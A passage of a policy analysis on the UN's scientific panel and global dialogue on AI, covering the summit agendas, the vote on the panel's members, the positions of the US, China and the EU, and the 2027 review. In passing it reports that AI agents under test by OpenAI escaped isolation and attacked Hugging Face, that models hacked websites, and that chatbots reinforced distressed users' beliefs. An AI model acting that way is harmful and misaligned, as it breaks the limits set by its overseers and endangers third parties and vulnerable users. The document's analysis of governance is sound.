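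| New Delhi, February 2026 | 13 days | Broad voluntary declaration; companies promise to share aggregate data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages |

The promises in Seoul were the most useful for safety. According to the 2026 edition, 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. But the companies can hardly have based those promises on a report that was four days old. The New Delhi promise on usage data could fill a gap, since evidence on what people use these models for remains minimal, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. That promise concerns adoption and jobs more than dangerous capabilities.

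The subject of the summits also changed. In 2023 US vice-president Kamala Harris spoke of addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk". In Paris her successor, J.D. Vance, said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". The summit titles also changed, from "Safety" at Bletchley Park to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in New Delhi. Each host chose its own agenda and did not have to start from the report. The UN Panel has a more secure role because its report must be presented at every Dialogue.

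### One scientist, two reports

Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, so people could easily mistake one for a new version of the other. The Safety Report covers risks from general-purpose AI and how to manage them. The Panel has to cover those risks as well as farming, schools, jobs and neglected languages, with fewer than half as many experts, so it will rarely go as deep as the Safety Report on a subject such as how models behave under testing.

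The Panel has a stronger claim to political legitimacy than the Safety Report because the smallest states had the same vote on its members as the largest. Only governments that nominated an adviser had a say in the Safety Report, and its secretariat belongs to one country, which has its own AI policy.

The Panel could sensibly rely on the Safety Report for technical detail and spend its time on what that report omits, such as whether a finding holds in countries with few AI specialists. Bengio's role in both makes this easy to arrange, but it also gives one scientist's judgement about which dangers matter most a lot of weight in both reports. Ressa and the other 38 Panel members can check that influence only if they re-examine the studies behind the most serious claims.

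### What transfers to AI

The ozone treaty is the most attractive model for AI governance, but probably the hardest to copy. Its members had to control a limited list of chemicals from a fairly small number of producers, and they could measure each chemical in tonnes and cut it by a percentage. AI also has few leading producers, but it has no comparable unit of measurement, and customers can use the same AI system to repair software or to attack it.

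Ozone negotiators also had substitutes for the chemicals they were restricting. Companies that stopped selling one coolant could sell the next, and some came to support the treaty for that reason. AI has no such substitute yet. Until someone develops reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems, a government that wants less risk will often have to accept less AI. This situation is closer to that of the climate negotiations, in which countries argue about who should bear the cost.

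Access to the evidence also differs. Scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported the ozone hole in 1985 from their own measurements above Antarctica, which they could take without a chemical company's permission. Researchers need the developer's permission to study how an unreleased AI model behaves.

AI also changes too quickly for the IPBES schedule, under which an assessment takes about three years. If the doubling rate the Panel reports continued for that long, AI agents could complete software tasks 35 to 512 times as long as those they can complete now. The trend may well not last three years, but even at a fraction of that rate, an assessment would describe systems that hardly anyone still used by the time it was finished.

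The UN should not copy line-by-line approval. It would take months that the Panel does not have, and Katowice showed that governments can approve a summary in October and disown it in December. Without approval, governments remain free to dismiss the Panel's findings, but that seems acceptable if it means the report comes out on time.

The habit of asking narrow questions transfers to AI much better. "Is AI safe?" is too broad to be useful, as "Does industry harm the atmosphere?" would have been in 2006. After the attack on Hugging Face, governments could ask which methods of isolating AI agents during tests have worked, how often the others failed and what each costs. Engineers from AI companies could help to answer, as chemical engineers do for ozone, and outsiders could check much of what they said. A formal request would have to come from the General Assembly.

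Governments could go further and set the test themselves. Suppose they agreed that an agent with internet access should stop within a minute of being told to in at least 999 of 1,000 trials. The Panel could then report which published results meet that threshold, much as the ozone experts apply governments' criteria to exemptions. Governments would have to agree on the threshold in the Dialogue, which would be difficult.

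The IPCC's open record of its reviews is worth copying on a smaller scale. The Panel could take outside comments for three weeks, rather than the IPCC's 14, and publish them with its replies so that readers can see which findings experts challenged.

The ozone treaty's regular review is harder to reproduce because the Dialogue has no binding controls to review. The Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue could still ask each government to state in writing which of the Panel's main findings it accepts, which it disputes and why. They should collect the replies separately, because if they tried to merge them into a single agreed sentence, delegates could spend the two days in New York arguing over wording.

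## Whether powerful states and companies will act on the results

Every UN member state had a vote on who would sit on the Panel, but most have no power over the companies whose systems it assesses. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. Many developing countries depend on AI that they cannot build, inspect or adapt, according to WAM's summary of the Panel's findings in *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026). Even if the Panel is right about frontier AI and the Dialogue agrees on a response, laboratories in San Francisco and Beijing might not change how they work.

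### The vote on the Panel's members

On 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on Guterres's list of 40 panel members. Earlier in the meeting, the General Assembly had appointed two members of another UN body without a vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

| Vote | States | Reasons on record |
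|---|---|---|
| 117 in favour | China, Russia, US allies in Europe and Asia, many developing countries | Independent science; a fair part for developing countries |
| 2 against | United States, Paraguay | United States: UN overreach. Paraguay: none |
| 2 abstentions | Tunisia, Ukraine | Ukraine: the Russian member. Tunisia: none |
| 72 with no recorded vote | All others | None |

Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Andrei Neznamov, a Russian expert on AI regulation and ethics. Its representative said Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and therefore a possible conflict of interest.

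That leaves the United States as the only country on record opposing the Panel itself, and it had passed up earlier chances to do so. The Assembly adopted the founding resolution in August 2025 without a vote. At the same meeting, the United States cast the only vote against an unrelated text, as the United Nations recorded, so it was willing to object alone. In December the Assembly welcomed both bodies again, also without a vote, in a document on the information society (IISD's *UNGA adopts outcome of high level meeting on WSIS+20*). The United States could hardly have complained before February about the "non-transparent way" the UN chose the members, but it could have raised its complaint about the UN's mandate earlier.

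### The American case

Lauren Lovelace of the US mission told the Assembly that the Panel and the Dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and would work with "like-minded nations" instead (AP, 2026).

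This is a weak objection to the Panel, because the Panel has no authority over AI and no one could cede any to it. China and Russia have three of its 40 members between them. Human rights, one of the core missions on Lovelace's list, is also one of the Dialogue's themes. The Panel has since suggested, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. If so, AI safety falls under another of those core missions.

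The objection is stronger when it concerns where the process might lead. On 23 November 2026, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, Secretary-General Guterres urged governments to set up a multilateral framework for AI risks by the following year, with independent oversight (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). An American official who feared in February that an assessment would grow into a regulator could now cite his call as support. But neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can create such a framework, and the United States could refuse to join it.

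Lovelace also argued that the UN should not "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. President Trump went further in November, saying the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also said the technology had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it". A Panel report cannot stop a product, but the worry is reasonable because other governments could use a report to justify laws that American companies must follow to sell abroad. Whether such a law does more harm than good depends on the law.

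The best American argument against the Panel may be that it is slow, though neither the UN's nor AP's account of Lovelace's speech mentions this. The Assembly took 11 months to turn the Global Digital Compact into the founding resolution and almost six more to appoint the members. The US government can move much faster. In May 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, and it already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (Wyckoff). American officials can therefore learn about some risks before the Panel has anything to read about them. The United States has good reason not to wait for the Panel, but this does little to justify opposing an assessment for countries that have no such access.

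The United States has not boycotted the process. A White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke in Geneva about economic growth and AI adoption. Two American professors, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the Panel in their personal capacity.

### China, the EU and developing countries

China voted for the members and urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". It also wanted the Panel's methods and reports to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development.

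China is also building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. But participants in the Brookings discussion that Wyckoff and his co-authors summarised noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and they thought China had helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy. Pan Jingyu, who directs a Chinese centre for AI cooperation, similarly said in Global Times' *Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area* (2026) that the low cost and openness of those models gave countries of the Global South new opportunities.

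China gives up little by supporting the Panel, because the Panel cannot inspect Chinese laboratories and most UN members support China's priority, capacity building. Its vote is therefore weak evidence that it would act on a finding if doing so slowed its companies down.

In its June statement to the Panel's Co-Chairs, the EU said it wants "effective multilateralism" with the UN "at its core" (*EU Statement*, 2026). It has pressed hardest for scientific independence. It also asked some of the most practical questions, including how governments should use the Panel's findings, which misuses of them would worry the Panel most, and how the Panel would communicate an obvious need for action without overstepping its mandate. The EU did not mention its own AI law, which gives it more power over AI companies than most UN members have.

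Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China at the February vote, called for "comprehensive international frameworks" that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. In November, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, warned that inequality would grow if the capacity to develop and govern AI stayed in a few rich regions. She called for immediate investment in local infrastructure, data and training (TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*).

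Some countries with leading roles in the UN Dialogue also work with the US on AI. Costa Rica, whose minister co-chaired the safety session in Geneva, and El Salvador, whose ambassador co-chaired the whole Dialogue, both joined Pax Silica in June. The EU has also joined this US-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI. In November the Republic of Korea and nine other countries signed a declaration under the initiative to protect AI technology from hostile actors, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*. Korea's UN ambassador had become Co-Chair of the second Dialogue a month earlier. Korea wants to be one of the world's top three AI powers (The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026)), so it has reasons to work with both the UN and the US.

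### Where else decisions happen

Several other venues influence frontier AI more directly than the Dialogue does. There is no public evidence that any of them uses the Panel's findings yet, but each could.

| Venue | What happens there | How the Panel's findings could enter |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Talks on AI risks; warnings of serious incidents | Shared definitions of an incident and of loss of control |
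| White House accord | Companies promise internal controls and outside audits | Auditors' choice of what to check |
| Government evaluation institutes | Experts test models, often before release | Comparison of which tests are reliable |
| EU and national law | Legislators set duties for companies | Risk categories, technical guidance and evidence for new rules |

The US–China dialogue could matter most, because these two governments can change what the leading laboratories do. When they announced it in September 2026, the White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US,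 China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

The United States and China also plan a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. It will work only if both have a similar idea of what is serious. The Panel's September brief already defines loss of control, and either government could adopt that definition without appearing to give in to the other. The Panel could not help with some of what the two governments discuss, such as military decisions made with AI, which are outside its mandate. Bessent has said that Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always be involved in those decisions, but no written statement after the talks included this.

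Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month. The Panel's account of how several safeguards failed at once in the attack on Hugging Face would help an auditor decide which controls to examine first. But the companies have not promised the UN anything, and no rule requires an auditor to consider the Panel's work.

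Government evaluation institutes have more technical access than the Panel, which can probably learn more from them about frontier models than they can from it. In November 2024 the United States, the EU and eight other governments launched a network of such institutes to work on common testing methods. The network did not include China. If the institutes published more of their results, the Panel could share them with every government, including those with no institute. The Panel could also tell a new institute which tests have already proved unreliable. However, evaluation efforts are only loosely connected, even within the United States. A US executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release, but it is unclear whether this will connect to the evaluations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

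The International AI Safety Report provides the best evidence that an assessment can influence law. The rules on reporting AI risks in California's SB 53 draw on it and on a report by the state. California matters especially because several frontier companies have their headquarters there. Participants in the Brookings discussion also said that the safety report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law. If they are right, one advisory report has helped shape law in both leading AI countries without a UN vote or policy recommendations.

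The UN Panel could follow the same route. In the EU, the scientific panel that supports the AI law could use the UN Panel's findings when it advises on risks from general-purpose models. The EU has also postponed the law's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, so officials have time to consider the UN Panel's 2027 report in their guidance.

### Use of the report so far

No national law, procurement rule or AI strategy is publicly known to cite the Panel's Preliminary Report. This is only weak evidence that governments are ignoring it, because five months is a short time in lawmaking, officials often use a report without citing it, and a reference in a ministry's working paper might be hard to find.

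The UN itself has used the Panel's work more visibly. Some participants in the Brookings discussion thought the report had given the UN a diagnosis that covered safety and security as well as capacity. Guterres and Mottley then hosted the Barbados summit on safety in November. But when Gill, the UN technology envoy, explained why they had called it, he pointed to incidents in which AI models had hacked into websites. He added that 135 countries had mentioned AI in their speeches to the Assembly in September, up from about 50 the year before (Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*). The incidents probably drew more attention from governments than the report did, although the report may have helped officials understand the incidents.

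### Whether the two bodies can matter without the leading states

Gill argues that risks "do not arise only at the frontier", because an AI system can also do harm wherever people use it without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions. A ministry buying a chatbot for schools can refuse one that reinforces whatever a distressed pupil believes, a behaviour the Panel has linked to several deaths. The ministry can do this without permission from Washington or Beijing, but it needs someone who can test the chatbot in the languages its pupils speak.

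Small countries also have more influence when they ask for the same thing. Suppose a company earns $1 million a year in profit in each of ten countries, and a safety test costs it $3 million a year. If only one country requires the test, the company loses less money by leaving that country than by running the test. If all ten require it, leaving would lose the company $10 million a year, so it has a financial reason to run the test.

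| What the countries require | Cost to the company | Profit at stake | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country requires a test | $3 million | $1 million | The company leaves that country |
| Ten countries require ten different tests | $30 million | $10 million | The company leaves all ten |
| Ten countries accept the same test | $3 million | $10 million | The company runs the test |

The Panel could report which test works best, and the Dialogue could help the ten countries agree to use it. In Barbados, Guterres similarly called for comparable assessments, common terms and more capacity to test AI locally, and said that a UN-supported network now had 27 centres of excellence in five regions (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026)). The example slightly overstates the countries' leverage, because it assumes that they can do without the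 product. A country that fears losing access will be slow to threaten a refusal. Since the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, some members of Pax Silica have been seeking reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models.

Buyers have even less influence over what happens before a product exists. OpenAI was testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, so no school or hospital could have prevented the attack by refusing to buy them. Only the governments of the places where laboratories operate have power over such tests. The claim that little can change without the United States and China is therefore mostly right for frontier development. It is too strong for the release of finished models, because the EU can set conditions for selling in its market. It also leaves out California, which can act when the federal government does not.

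A company could also act without waiting for its government, but if it delays a model alone, it may lose customers to a rival. Several executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for slower development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. Those who want a slowdown have reason to cite the Panel, because a warning from the UN looks less self-serving than one from a company, but their opponents can cite the Panel's many caveats.

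Companies take part in UN work when it suits them. In July, senior figures from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia joined heads of state on a new AI for Good Global Commission, which put the 2.2 billion people still offline at the top of its agenda. Those people are potential customers, so the companies' participation is weak evidence of how they would respond to a finding that cost them money.

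The Brookings participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance without cooperation between the United States and China on specific issues, such as how to respond to incidents involving open models. They also agreed that American involvement would improve any forum's chances.

### The 2027 decision

The UN General Assembly may reconsider the terms of both bodies at its high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, but it did not say what happens if it decides nothing. Participants at Brookings thought the Dialogue had a mandate for only one more session. The founding resolution can be read as allowing more, since it makes the Dialogue annual with no end date and says where it will "initially" meet in 2026 and 2027. If the Dialogue continues, the 2028 session would return to Geneva, since the two host cities alternate, although the resolution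 does not name the UN conference it would accompany. The Panel has more time, as its members' terms run for another 17 months after the review.

The United States has no veto in the Assembly, so a majority like the one in February could renew both bodies over its objection. The United States could still make them much less useful by staying away or discouraging its companies from cooperating. Supporters may therefore offer it a weaker Dialogue in return for its acceptance.

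The Panel's first comprehensive report, due by May 2027, will be the last that governments see before the review. Developing countries hold most of the Assembly's votes, which gives Panel members a reason to write at length about capacity and access. These subjects are in the mandate and deserve space, but they could crowd out the question of how to control AI agents, which many governments find remote. The Panel also has more to lose by offending China, which supports it, than by offending a government that already voted against it. These pressures are probably mild, because the members keep their seats until 2029 whatever the Assembly decides and have careers elsewhere.

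The pressure on the Dialogue is stronger. Its Co-Chairs must bring common understandings to the review, and the Center on International Cooperation expects the result to set a precedent for what the Dialogue becomes after its current mandate. In September, a vague text that everyone accepted would look better than an ambitious one that governments had failed to agree on in May. Governments that dislike the Dialogue can use this pressure to demand weaker wording, and those that want funding to build capacity can hold out until it is promised.

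The review will draw on a progress report by the Secretary-General and on contributions from stakeholders, according to the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13*. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to produce that report. The new Secretary-General could ask each government which of the Panel's findings it had used in a law, a purchase or a safety test, and publish the answers. The Panel and the Dialogue would then have a reason to help governments use the evidence in the months before the review.
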